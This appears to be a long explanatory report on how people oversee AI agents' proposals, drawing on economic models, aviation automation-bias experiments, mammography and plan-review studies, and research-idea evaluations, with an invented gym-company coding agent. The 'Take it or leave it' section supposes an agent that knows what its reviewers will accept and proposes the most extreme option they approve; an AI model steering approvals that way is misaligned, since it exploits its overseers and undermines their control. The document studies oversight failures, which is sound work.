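The left side is the benefit of extra checking, and the right side is the effort it takes. The benefit is smaller when the proposer is better informed (higher *e*) or better aligned (higher *α*), so the reviewer checks less. Overload also reduces checking, because it makes each extra check take more effort.

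As an invented example, let *B* be 1 and *g*(*E*) be *E*²/2, so the best *E* is 1 − *αe*. With an agent that has *e* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.6, the reviewer informs herself 70% of the time. With a better agent, where both are 0.9, she does so only 19% of the time.

The reviewer approves slightly more unwanted projects with the better agent, though one might expect fewer. In a special case of the model where *α* is the probability that both parties prefer the same project, she approves a project other than her favourite with probability (1 − *E*)*e*(1 − *α*). This rises from 6% with the old agent to 7.3% with the new one. Her payoff still increases from about 0.55 to 0.83, because she saves effort and misses fewer good projects. That is less reassuring for people who are harmed by her mistakes but don't share in the time she saves, such as the accountants who need the script.

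The model assumes that both sides investigate at the same time, but a team with a list in front of it can wait for a proposal and then decide how hard to check. In that case *e* no longer affects how much the team checks, and only better alignment reduces checking, because Aghion and Tirole also assume that a proposer who has learned nothing recommends nothing, so any proposal comes from someone informed. An agent that always lists eight proposals, however little it knows, would break that second assumption. The team would then have to estimate how often the agent is informed, and a good track record would again be a reason to check less.

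They also assume that even the proposer's favourite project leaves the reviewer no worse off than doing nothing. They note that if some projects could harm her, she may withhold approval until the proposer provides information that rules those out. A team that approves deletions without that information takes a bigger risk than the reviewer in the basic model.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* develops a related model and tests it on 181 professional recruiters. In the model, a recruiter sees an AI's assessment of a candidate and can either rely on it or make the effort to find out the truth. If a recruiter considers that effort as bad as a 10% chance of error, they won't check when the assessment leaves them 93% sure, and they will be wrong in 7% of such cases. People check everything if the AI is useless and have no need to check if it is perfect, but between those extremes a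 better AI can lead to worse decisions.

Each recruiter judged 44 applicants on mathematical ability alone. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international skills survey, so he knew each person's score. Some recruiters had no AI. The rest received recommendations that were right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and their instructions stated the accuracy. Recruiters got feedback on whether their first 12 judgments were right, and the main analysis covers the other 32. Each result below for recruiters with AI is the average for recruiters without AI plus the estimated effect of the tool.

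| Accuracy of the AI | How often recruiters followed it | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 85% tool followed it more often than those with the 75% tool and spent about 11 seconds less on each application. Both models predict differences in this direction. But the time gap arose because recruiters with the 75% tool slowed down, while those with the 85% tool took about as long as those with no AI. The number of sections clicked open also hardly differed between groups. So the experiment doesn't show that a good AI made recruiters work less than they would have without one.

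The evidence on accuracy is weaker still. Recruiters with the 85% tool made correct decisions one percentage point less often than those with the 75% tool, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). The gap was clearer on a ten-point scale that also measured confidence, but *p* was still 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which is more than these numbers support.

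Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out a bigger problem for the idea that these recruiters trusted the AI too much. If they had followed the 85% tool every time, they would have been right 85% of the time instead of 74%, so they lost accuracy by overruling it. Experience may have made this worse, since the near-perfect tool raised accuracy by 11 points among experienced recruiters and by 17 among the others. Collins also notes that the instructions gave the better tool both a warmer description and a higher accuracy figure, so we can't tell which one the recruiters responded to. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the time result.

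He is probably right about time. The experiment supports the part of the theory that people look harder when they hear that a tool is less reliable. Whether this catches errors depends on what the reviewer can find. Recruiters working alone were right less often than the worse tool, so their extra checking could add little. A developer who can ask the accountants about a script has information that the agent lacks, and so loses more by not checking.

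### Take it or leave it

A reviewer who fully understands every proposal can still end up with a bad result if someone else chooses the options. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled a committee that wants the largest budget it can get and puts a spending proposal to a vote. Voters can accept or reject it, and if they reject it, spending returns to a default set by law. In Oregon, a school district's default depended on a figure linked to its 1916 budget, and in many districts it was zero. A voter in one of those districts who wanted a modest budget might have had to vote for a lavish one, because the alternative was no money.

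Lupia (2004) sets out a version with one proposer and one person who can accept or veto, which is closer to an agent and its reviewer. In an invented case, the gym company's software supports 10 old invoice formats. The team would like to keep 6. The agent favours the simplest possible code and would keep none. The team's loss is the distance from its ideal:

loss = |number of formats kept − 6|

Keeping all 10 formats means a loss of 4. The team will therefore accept any number from 2 to 10, assuming, as Romer and Rosenthal do, that people vote yes when they are indifferent. The agent proposes 2, the closest it can get to zero, and the team accepts. The team has gone from 4 formats too many to 4 too few, so it is no better off.

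A reviewer may miss an error because the proposal contains no false statement. If the proposal is no worse than the current situation, a reviewer who asks only "is this at least as good as what we have?" will correctly answer yes. The error is that nobody compared the proposal with a better alternative.

The worse the current situation is for the team, the more extreme a proposal the agent can get approved. For a status quo *q* between 6 and 12, the agent's best offer is 12 − *q*. If the team had already cut the formats to 8, the agent could go no lower than 4, but if there were 12, it could get rid of them all. Romer and Rosenthal make the same point about plans to review government programmes from a budget of zero. Such plans aim to cut waste, but they could strengthen an agency that controls the proposal, because legislators would fear that rejecting it would leave the programme with no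 money.

All this depends on the reviewer having to accept or reject the proposal as written. A reviewer who can edit it changes 2 to 6, and a rival proposal to keep 6 would also win. Editing a number is easy, but editing is harder when the agent suggests one way of reorganising the payment code and the team would have to design the better way itself. Google's Jules lets a developer start a suggestion or dismiss it, which looks more like the Oregon ballot, although the developer can still write a separate request.

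Romer and Rosenthal also assume that everyone knows what each option would do. In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) writes that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. A reviewer who doesn't know what each option would do can end up worse off. Lupia (1992) identifies conditions under which any uncertainty among voters leaves them choosing between the status quo and the proposer's favourite policy. If the gym team couldn't tell how many formats a plan would remove, the agent would have no reason to stop at 2. The team would be choosing between 10 and 0, and accepting the plan would leave it worse off than rejecting it.

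It is less obvious that a coding agent behaves like the committee, which has a goal and knows exactly which proposals will be accepted. An agent with the same preference but no strategy might propose removing all the formats, which the team would refuse, leaving it with 10. If an agent's proposals were spread evenly between 2 and 10, the team would end up only about two formats from its ideal on average, a real improvement. So the bleak result requires an agent that both favors one direction and knows what the team will accept.

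### What isn't on the list

Suppose 10 tasks need doing and the agent proposes 6 of them. A perfect reviewer approves those 6 and rejects anything flawed, for a detection rate of 100%, but the other 4 tasks, 40% of the work, remain undone. Changing the approval cutoff, putting in more effort or editing individual proposals would not fix this, because the 4 missing tasks were never proposed.

A second list can. If the team's own search, made without looking at the agent's list, finds half of the needed tasks, the two lists together cover

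1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

or 8 tasks out of 10. Three of the 8 are on both lists, 3 are only on the agent's and 2 are only on the team's.

The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that the team is just as likely to find a task the agent missed as one the agent found. If the team and the agent have very different information, together they could find all 10 tasks. If the team looks where the agent looked, all 5 of its tasks could already be on the agent's list, and the total would stay at 6. Two scans of the same code, for example, would both miss the failing backup. Reading the agent's list first may also lead the team to look in the same places, which is a reason to have reviewers write their own list beforehand.

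People may not make their own list of tasks once the agent has supplied one. If the gym team stops doing its own search, it misses the 2 tasks that only it would have noticed, and the backup could be one of them. A manager counting finished tasks would still see progress, because the total rises from 5 to 6.

The same arithmetic also supports letting agents propose work. The team would not have thought of the 3 tasks that only the agent found, such as the limit on password attempts, however carefully it reviewed its own ideas. Aghion and Tirole's boss is in a similar position. If she knows nothing about the possible projects, she won't start any, because some would do real harm. A proposal from someone better informed gives her something worth approving.

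Suppose each needed task is worth one unit. If the team keeps making its own list, the agent adds 3 units, so it is worth having unless the flawed proposals the team approves do more than 3 units of damage. If the agent's list replaces the team's, the gain is only 1 unit, and a single bad deletion could cancel that gain. Real tasks differ far more in value than this assumes. Without a backup, the company could lose its billing records, and no number of clearer error messages would make up for that loss.

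## What have experiments on automation found about machines that choose and people who consent?

Many experiments on how people work with automation come from aviation, where a machine may monitor the gauges, recommend a response or fly the plane. In a simulator, researchers can make the machine fail on purpose and count how many people notice. They can also change which part of the work the machine does while keeping everything else the same, which would be hard to do with a real company's billing software.

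### Choosing and acting

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber divided a simulated control task into four parts: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They shared these parts between person and computer in various ways, tested 30 people, and had the automation fail several times.

People performed best when the computer carried out the actions, but only while everything worked. After a failure, people who had left the actions to the computer had more trouble recovering. At the gym company, a developer who hasn't touched the payment code since the agent took over its updates would probably take longer to trace a rounding bug.

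Automating the selection of an option improved performance only slightly, but it reduced people's workload and gave them a better grasp of what was going on. This counts against the view that handing over choices is always riskier than handing over actions. People who didn't have to choose may have had more attention left for the displays. The choice was also limited, because the experimenters had set the goal. It was more like letting the agent choose how to repair the invoice clock than letting it decide what the team should do this week.

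Performance was significantly lower when the person and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. In a task that keeps changing, considering more options may leave less time to act on any of them. The earlier calculation in favour of having the team make its own list of tasks alongside the agent's included only how many needed tasks the two lists would cover, and ignored the time it takes to write and compare them. But a team planning its week can spare a few extra minutes, so the finding is a stronger warning about joint decisions made in a hurry than about a second list.

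### Wrong advice and missing advice

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid. Skitka's report for NASA describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They mainly had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, but they also had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone.

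Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. They were told that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong recommendation for the other six.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce (errors of omission), while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions (errors of commission). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although they could have checked each one against a gauge or map on the same screen.

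The published summary says that the students without an aid did better at monitoring. That is true of the events the aid failed to announce, but not of all 100 events:

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 that it missed or got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The middle row is the difference between the other two, and it favors the students without the aid. For the unannounced events, the researchers counted any response as noticing, even a wrong one. Students without the aid also received no wrong instructions to follow. The aid's overall advantage may therefore be larger than five events.

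Even on these numbers, an aid that was right 88% of the time was worth having. Each event it handled correctly raised the average score by about 0.13, and each one it got wrong or missed lowered it by about 0.52. One failure cancelled about four successes, so if people's habits had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five. This calculation treats all events as equally important, which is reasonable for buttons in a simulator but not for a billing system with a failing backup.

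The students underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. But those who believed that it made them more accurate, or that it relieved them of responsibility, tended to make more errors of both kinds, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66. Students who gave higher estimates of how often its instructions were wrong tended to make fewer errors. Which caused which is unclear, because a student who had caught the aid's mistakes would naturally give a higher estimate.

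The aid didn't improve people's joystick control, so they didn't make up for the missed events by flying better. They also found the work as difficult as the other group did.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which professional pilots, rather than students, flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Before the flight, the researchers reminded them of five signs of an engine fire besides the warning message. When the warning system falsely reported a fire, virtually all of them shut down the engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

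A company that asks its developers whether they check an agent's suggestions could get equally sincere answers and learn little about what they do.

Skitka's next experiment tested some obvious remedies with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some received the word "Verify" with each instruction. The researchers also varied the training. One group learned that they could check the aid, another that they must, and a third learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them.

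Adding a second person made no measurable difference, though that person also had multiplication problems to do. Neither the prompt nor the order to verify had a significant effect. Participants who learned about the two kinds of error missed unannounced events about as often as everyone else, but they followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could check.

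This difference between the two errors makes sense, because a sceptical person who is told to reset a gauge knows which one to check, but has to keep watching every gauge to catch an event the aid hasn't announced.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

A mammography study suggests that missing prompts can also mislead professionals whose only task is to look. The software places prompts on suspicious areas of breast X-rays, and a trained reader then decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) first gave 20 readers 60 cases along with the software's output. Half the cases contained cancer, and the researchers had picked them so that the output was wrong for about 15 of these 30.

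The results were unexpected, so the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the software's output. On average, the readers who had the software's help detected a smaller share of the cancers. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly.

Because half the cases contained cancer, the tendency to miss rare targets can't easily explain the difference. The readers could see the whole X-ray, marked or not, and didn't have to steer anything at the same time. Some may have treated unmarked areas as cleared by the software.

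The two groups in this comparison were different people, so some of the gap could reflect who was in each group. Alberdi and colleagues call automation bias only a possible explanation. The software was also wrong about far more cancers than usual, because the researchers wanted plenty of failures to study. Their results therefore show what can happen when a prompt is missing, but not whether the software does more harm than good in ordinary screening. In some other studies, radiologists found significantly more cancers with such software, while in others it made almost no difference.

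### A diagnosis or a recommendation

An automated aid can show people what is wrong and leave the response to them, or it can recommend a response. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), Sarter and Schroeder tested both kinds with 27 commercial pilots whose simulated aircraft picked up ice. One group of nine had no aid. Another had a "status display", which showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and the third had a "command display", which recommended a response.

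Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, which reproduced the shaking that ice can cause. Eight approaches involved ice on the wing, eight involved ice on the tail, and four had no ice. The displays were right 70% of the time.

Pilots handled icing better with correct information from either display than with no aid, and worse when the information was wrong. Wrong information did more harm when it came from the command display and when pilots were unfamiliar with the type of icing.

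Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, give some figures from the experiment. Pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% of the time with accurate information and 89% of the time with inaccurate information. If *r* is the share of the time that the aid is right, the overall stall rate is

0.18*r* + 0.89(1 − *r*)

At *r* = 0.7, it comes to about 39%, which is worse than having no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to do as well as no aid. The calculation is rough because Bragg and colleagues don't say which display or type of ice the figures cover, and 89% could be as few as eight cases out of nine. Still, it fits with the student experiment, where the aid was right more often and improved the students' overall score.

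The status display is probably safer when it is wrong because the pilot still has to work out a response. A pilot who is told that there is ice on the tail may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving that way. One who is told what to do can skip that step. The two displays would look like this in the gym company's list:

- **Status:** "No other code calls this export script."
- **Command:** "Delete this export script."

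Someone reading the first message might ask who does use the script, whereas the second already includes the agent's conclusion that nobody does. Google's Jules combines the two kinds of message. The pilots in the experiment had one or the other, so we can't tell from the results how people would treat a combination.

Sarter and Schroeder prefer status displays in high-risk work unless the system can be assumed perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues add an exception for emergencies. A pilot about to stall may have no time to turn a diagnosis into a response, so an immediate recommendation could be worth the risk that it is wrong. Few suggested coding tasks are that urgent. For example, removing a script that has sat unused for two years can usually wait.

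### When pilots consent

Agents like Jules work most like "management by consent", in which the machine proposes a goal or an action and waits for a person to agree before going ahead. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested how well this protects against mistakes. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents and responded to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Every descent contained a conflict that a pilot should have caught before letting the automation go ahead.

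Some of these conflicts were in the goal, and others in how the automation carried it out. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, define them more precisely. The gym company examples are invented:

| Type of conflict | In the cockpit | At the gym company |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible goal | Descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one | Move to a library version that doesn't exist |
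| Inappropriate goal | Follow a clearance that conflicts with a regulation or other flight constraint | Delete a script that the accountants need |
| Does less than expected | The automation carries out only part of what the pilot expected | Update the library in one of the two places that use it |
| Does more than expected | The automation makes an extra change | Update the library and change how charges are rounded |
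| Does it differently | The automation performs the task in an undesirable way | Update the library by copying it into the company's own code |

The pilots often missed the conflict and so did not stop the automation, especially when they were short of time. They were particularly bad at spotting conflicts in how the automation carried out the clearance. Among these conflicts, they were most likely to miss those where the automation did more than they expected.

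*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how some flight computers respond when a pilot selects a different runway. They also delete all the altitude restrictions for the descent, because these may no longer apply. The pilot expects the runway to change and checks that it has, but research suggests that pilots often don't check whether the restrictions are still there, since they have no reason to think that the computer would remove them.

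Olson describes this as monitoring based on expectations. Pilots used to scan all their instruments regularly. In highly automated cockpits, they tend to look at particular readings to confirm that the machine did what they wanted. This works well for noticing when the machine has done too little, because the expected result is missing, but badly for noticing extra actions, which could show up on any reading.

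Code review has one advantage here, because a developer can see every line that changed, including the extra change. But a long list of changes can be hard to check. In one simulator study that Olson cites, almost a quarter of the pilots who opened the screen with the information they needed still missed the error, because the screen was full of similar-looking numbers. So a record that a developer opened a file isn't proof that they took in what was there.

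Pilots were better at catching bad goals than bad methods, but they had something to compare a goal with. The altimeter shows that an aircraft at 8,000 feet can't descend to 10,000, and regulations and flight constraints exist before the clearance arrives. The gym team has no equivalent way to check whether the export script is still useful. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that people can catch a bad goal when they have an independent standard for it. Without one, it may still be harder to judge what a machine should do than how it does it.

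The goals also came from air traffic control rather than the aircraft's computer, which may have affected how closely pilots examined them. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control were worse at spotting conflicts. A developer might place some of the same trust in suggestions from a tool that the company has bought and approved.

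More surprisingly, low trust in the automation also went with worse detection. One guess is that the pilots who distrusted it understood it less well and so couldn't predict what it would do. The finding doesn't quite fit with Skitka's, in which students made fewer errors if they thought the aid was often wrong. Telling reviewers to trust an agent less may not help unless they also know what to expect from it.

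### Using these results for language-model agents

None of these experiments used a language model, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to one. Students in a simulator approved 65% of bad suggestions, but the gym team's rate could differ. How far the findings apply depends on which features of the cockpit caused them.

The finding about missing prompts seems the most likely to apply, because people who expect a machine to alert them to problems have less reason to look for problems themselves, and this is also true with a list of coding tasks. But Skitka's students had only about ten seconds to respond before a gauge returned to normal, while also using a joystick. Some might have noticed the problem if they'd had another minute. The gym team has had about 21 mornings to see the backup's warning. However, the students could see all their gauges, while nothing on the agent's list would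 prompt the team to check the inbox.

Choosing among fixed options is also different from judging a piece of writing. The pilots in the icing experiment had only two locations to consider. If the display indicated the wing and a pilot was confident it was wrong, the tail was the obvious alternative. But a team can reject the agent's plan for the payment code without knowing what a better one would be.

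A reviewer can question a language-model agent, though, whereas the pilots couldn't question their displays. The team could ask whether anyone outside the codebase runs the export script. It would be useful for the agent to answer that it has no way of knowing, but a confident answer based on the code alone may leave the team worse off than before it asked. The older experiments don't show which effect would be larger, because their machines gave short messages and couldn't answer questions.

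Training probably gives pilots an advantage over developers. Pilots practise standard procedures, know what a normal descent looks like, and have reliable instruments, yet they still missed conflicts and shut down engines that were not on fire. A developer may know one part of the billing software very well and have never seen another. The pilots' failures are therefore more worrying for coding teams, though developers can partly compensate by taking longer and asking colleagues.

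The machines in these experiments also failed fairly often. The students' aid failed on 12% of events, the icing displays were wrong 30% of the time, and the mammography software was wrong about half the cancers. A good agent may propose flawed tasks much less often. People would then have fewer errors to catch, but they might catch a smaller share of them, because rare targets are easy to miss.

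The effects of a bad decision take longer to appear in office work than in flight. A pilot in the icing experiment who followed bad advice could feel the aircraft stall. If the gym team deletes the export script in January, it may not learn of the mistake until the accountants need the script at the end of March. Olson lists learning from experience as one of the jobs of a person who supervises automation, and warns that people can learn the wrong lesson. The team might approve another fifty suggestions by March and take the absence of complaints as evidence that its reviews are working.

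When tasks are longer, a single act of consent covers more. The pilots agreed to fairly specific changes and could watch what the aircraft did next. A developer who clicks Start may set off several hours of work, and the agent has many chances to do more than anyone expected. Conflicts in which the automation did more than expected were the hardest for the pilots to catch, even over a single descent. A developer can undo a code change more easily than a pilot can recover from a stall, but must first notice that something is wrong.

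The biggest difference is in how the goal is chosen. The computers in these experiments announced events, diagnosed ice, selected options or carried out instructions, but they did not decide the purpose of the flight. The students knew that a gauge in the red needed a response, and the pilots knew that they wanted to land safely. We can therefore learn a good deal from the experiments about how people handle a machine's suggestions when they already know their goal, but much less about a Monday meeting in which the suggestions help to set that goal.

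## How well do people judge plans and research ideas written by AI?

People have trouble telling a good AI plan from a bad one by reading it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. The agent, which ran on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into a single action. The tasks were simulated, so no real money moved.

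The researchers chose the tasks so that three of the agent's plans were sound and three were flawed. They split participants into four groups. One could edit the plan, one could supervise the execution by approving or changing each action, one could do both, and one could do neither. All participants also said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

In the two groups that couldn't edit, people trusted the flawed plans as often as the sound ones, 87% of the time. If we treat distrust as rejection, the detection and false alarm rates were both 13%, no better than rejecting plans at random.

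The results for the 63 people who could neither edit nor supervise show how little their trust had to do with what happened next:

| Task | Agent's plan | People who trusted it | Runs that came out right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Change some alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
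| Book return flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

The currency plan put both exchanges in the same step. Because the agent could take only one action per step, it left one exchange out. The training at the start had covered this rule, so people could have spotted the problem, but only by thinking about how the agent worked as well as about currency.

In the credit card and Japan tasks, the quality of the plan was a poor guide to the outcome. He and colleagues count trust in the credit card plan as misplaced because the plan had a flaw, yet it usually worked. The Japan plan had no flaw, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, so someone who correctly approved the plan could still get the wrong trip.

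### Editing the plan and watching the work

In the earlier invoice-format example, being able to edit helped the reviewer only because the edit was an improvement. In this experiment, 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one, and on average their edits made the plans slightly worse.

The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5. Editing lowered the scores of sound plans by about 0.37 points on average and barely changed the average score of flawed ones. The flawed currency plan improved from 2.0 to about 2.35, and 10–13% of its runs then succeeded, up from none. But for the alarm plan, which was sound before editing, the success rate fell from around 92% to around 78%.

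If this pattern held elsewhere, editing would do more harm as agents improved, because more of their plans would already be sound. It may not hold for experts, since these were paid online participants using an unfamiliar plan format. A developer who knows the billing code would probably make better edits.

Supervising the execution helped most when the agent's mistake was visible. In the Japan task, it raised the success rate from about 5% to 23%, so most people still ended up with the wrong itinerary. Across all six tasks, people who could both edit and supervise succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 54% for those who could do neither, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Taking part was also more demanding, and it made people less confident but no better at telling right results from wrong ones.

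One participant wrote that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The flaws were easy to miss because the plans were well organised and covered most of what the task asked for. A newer model than GPT-3.5-turbo would presumably write fewer flawed plans, but there is no obvious reason why the remaining flaws would be easier to see.

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) reports a similar gap between trust and outcomes when people carried out the plans themselves, which suggests that the agent's unreliable execution may not fully explain the gap. In the study, 126 people used AI-written plans to answer multi-step questions, with 4,388 attempts in all. They did about equally well with plans they preferred and plans they didn't. Their preferences were strongly linked to superficial features, such as how short a plan was and how closely it resembled the question.

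### Finding the error in finished work

Reviewers have more evidence to judge once the agent has finished. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that looks things up and completes tasks on the web. The agent leaves a long record of its steps, with explanations and screenshots. The researchers ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

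In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. They and the agent completed 31 attempts, 16 of which had a wrong result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them ended up with the correct answer. Reviewers who notice an error may still be unable to correct it if they have to find information that the agent couldn't.

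The second study tested three shorter ways of presenting a finished run:

- **Flowchart:** a diagram of the agent's steps.
- **Citations:** a written summary with links to screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, plus the assumptions the agent had made.

When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between designs, which may explain some of the gap.

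Several people who approved wrong answers said that the process looked reasonable, and one wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But a reasonable way of looking for a price can still produce the wrong price. The flowchart made the overall process easy to follow, which may have encouraged people to judge the process instead of the answer.

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full record, so that clicking on a requirement led to the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants each reviewed four answers with this display and four with the usual one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

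| | Usual display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a correct answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people wrongly rejected two fewer correct answers. They caught the same number of errors as before. They seem to have caught them faster, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

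The change in confidence is more worrying. With the usual display, people were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one. A company could have used that difference, for example by rechecking hesitant approvals. With the new display the difference disappeared, so hesitation no longer helped identify errors. This finding also rests on a small number of judgments, but it is a good reason not to evaluate a review tool by its users' confidence.

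The checklist may be partly responsible. The display showed a green tick beside a requirement even when the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks might have raised people's confidence. Reviewers who relied on the ticks were again checking the agent's work against its own account.

Even 13 out of 24 may be optimistic for everyday work. These people knew their job was to find errors, and half the answers contained one. Several said they wouldn't go to so much trouble in everyday life.

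### Research ideas, before and after someone tries them

A reviewer can check an agent's answer about aquarium prices against the aquarium's price list. Judging whether a project is worth doing is harder, and is closer to what the gym team has to do on Monday morning. The best evidence on how well people make such judgments comes from two linked studies of research ideas.

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle human language, wrote or reviewed research ideas. Reviewers didn't know which ideas came from an AI system. They rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the researchers' and slightly less feasible.

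Ratings of written ideas don't show whether the ideas work, so Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers each carry out one idea from the first study. AI had written 24 of the ideas and people had written 19. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. The researchers couldn't change the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about the results. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

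| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas after the work | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Once the ideas were carried out, the overall score of the AI ideas fell by about 2.0 points and that of the human ideas by about 0.6. A manager choosing by the scores given on paper would have funded the AI ideas, which were 0.8 points ahead before the work but 0.6 behind after it.

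That final gap could be chance if we count each idea once, so the study doesn't establish that the AI ideas were worse. It is much clearer that scores fell further for the AI ideas than for the human ideas (*p* = 0.004 for the overall score). The AI ideas looked better on paper than they turned out to be, much more so than the human ideas.

The human ideas didn't lose points for novelty, excitement or effectiveness when reviewers had a whole paper to criticise, which suggests that harsher reviewing doesn't explain why the AI ideas did. Reviewers also rated the code equally highly in both groups and found the papers about equally faithful to the original ideas. This is evidence against poor work on the AI ideas, although the people who carried them out spent less time, about 94 hours on average against 113 for the human ideas.

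A better explanation is that reviewers of a proposal have to imagine the results, and may imagine good ones. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Once reviewers could see the experiments, they noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing requirements, which they had rarely mentioned before.

Some of the AI ideas also included steps that were hard to carry out. One relied partly on a dataset that doesn't exist. Another proposed having native speakers of several languages judge the results, which one reviewer of the proposal thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used an AI judge instead, to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human judgment. Six of the 24 AI ideas had a change like this, and none of the human ideas did. When Si and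 colleagues excluded those six, the AI ideas still lost significantly more points than the human ideas.

An approver could allow for this by subtracting a couple of points from every AI idea's score. That would correct the average but wouldn't help the approver choose among the ideas. For AI ideas, the correlation between the overall score on paper and the overall score after the work was −0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 means no linear relationship. For human ideas it was 0.16, so the experts weren't much better at predicting which of their own colleagues' ideas would score well.

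Each idea had only a few reviewers, and disagreement between them would weaken the correlations even if they had some skill, so the weak correlations don't prove that expert approval is worthless. But they suggest that approving an idea on paper is mostly permission to try it. An organisation that uses this approval as its main check on quality is relying on a judgment that barely predicted the result in this study.

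How much this matters depends on how much time a trial takes. Testing one of these ideas took more than 100 hours, while the gym team can check within minutes whether a change makes the monthly report faster. With the export script, though, the team would learn nothing from a trial until the accountants looked for it.

The ideas were all about ways of prompting language models and came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Newer models may propose better ideas or describe them more realistically.

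### When the reviewers had already done the research

A more recent study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), used a newer model and unusually well-prepared reviewers. It took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One concerned the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed.

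To answer each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and additional computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

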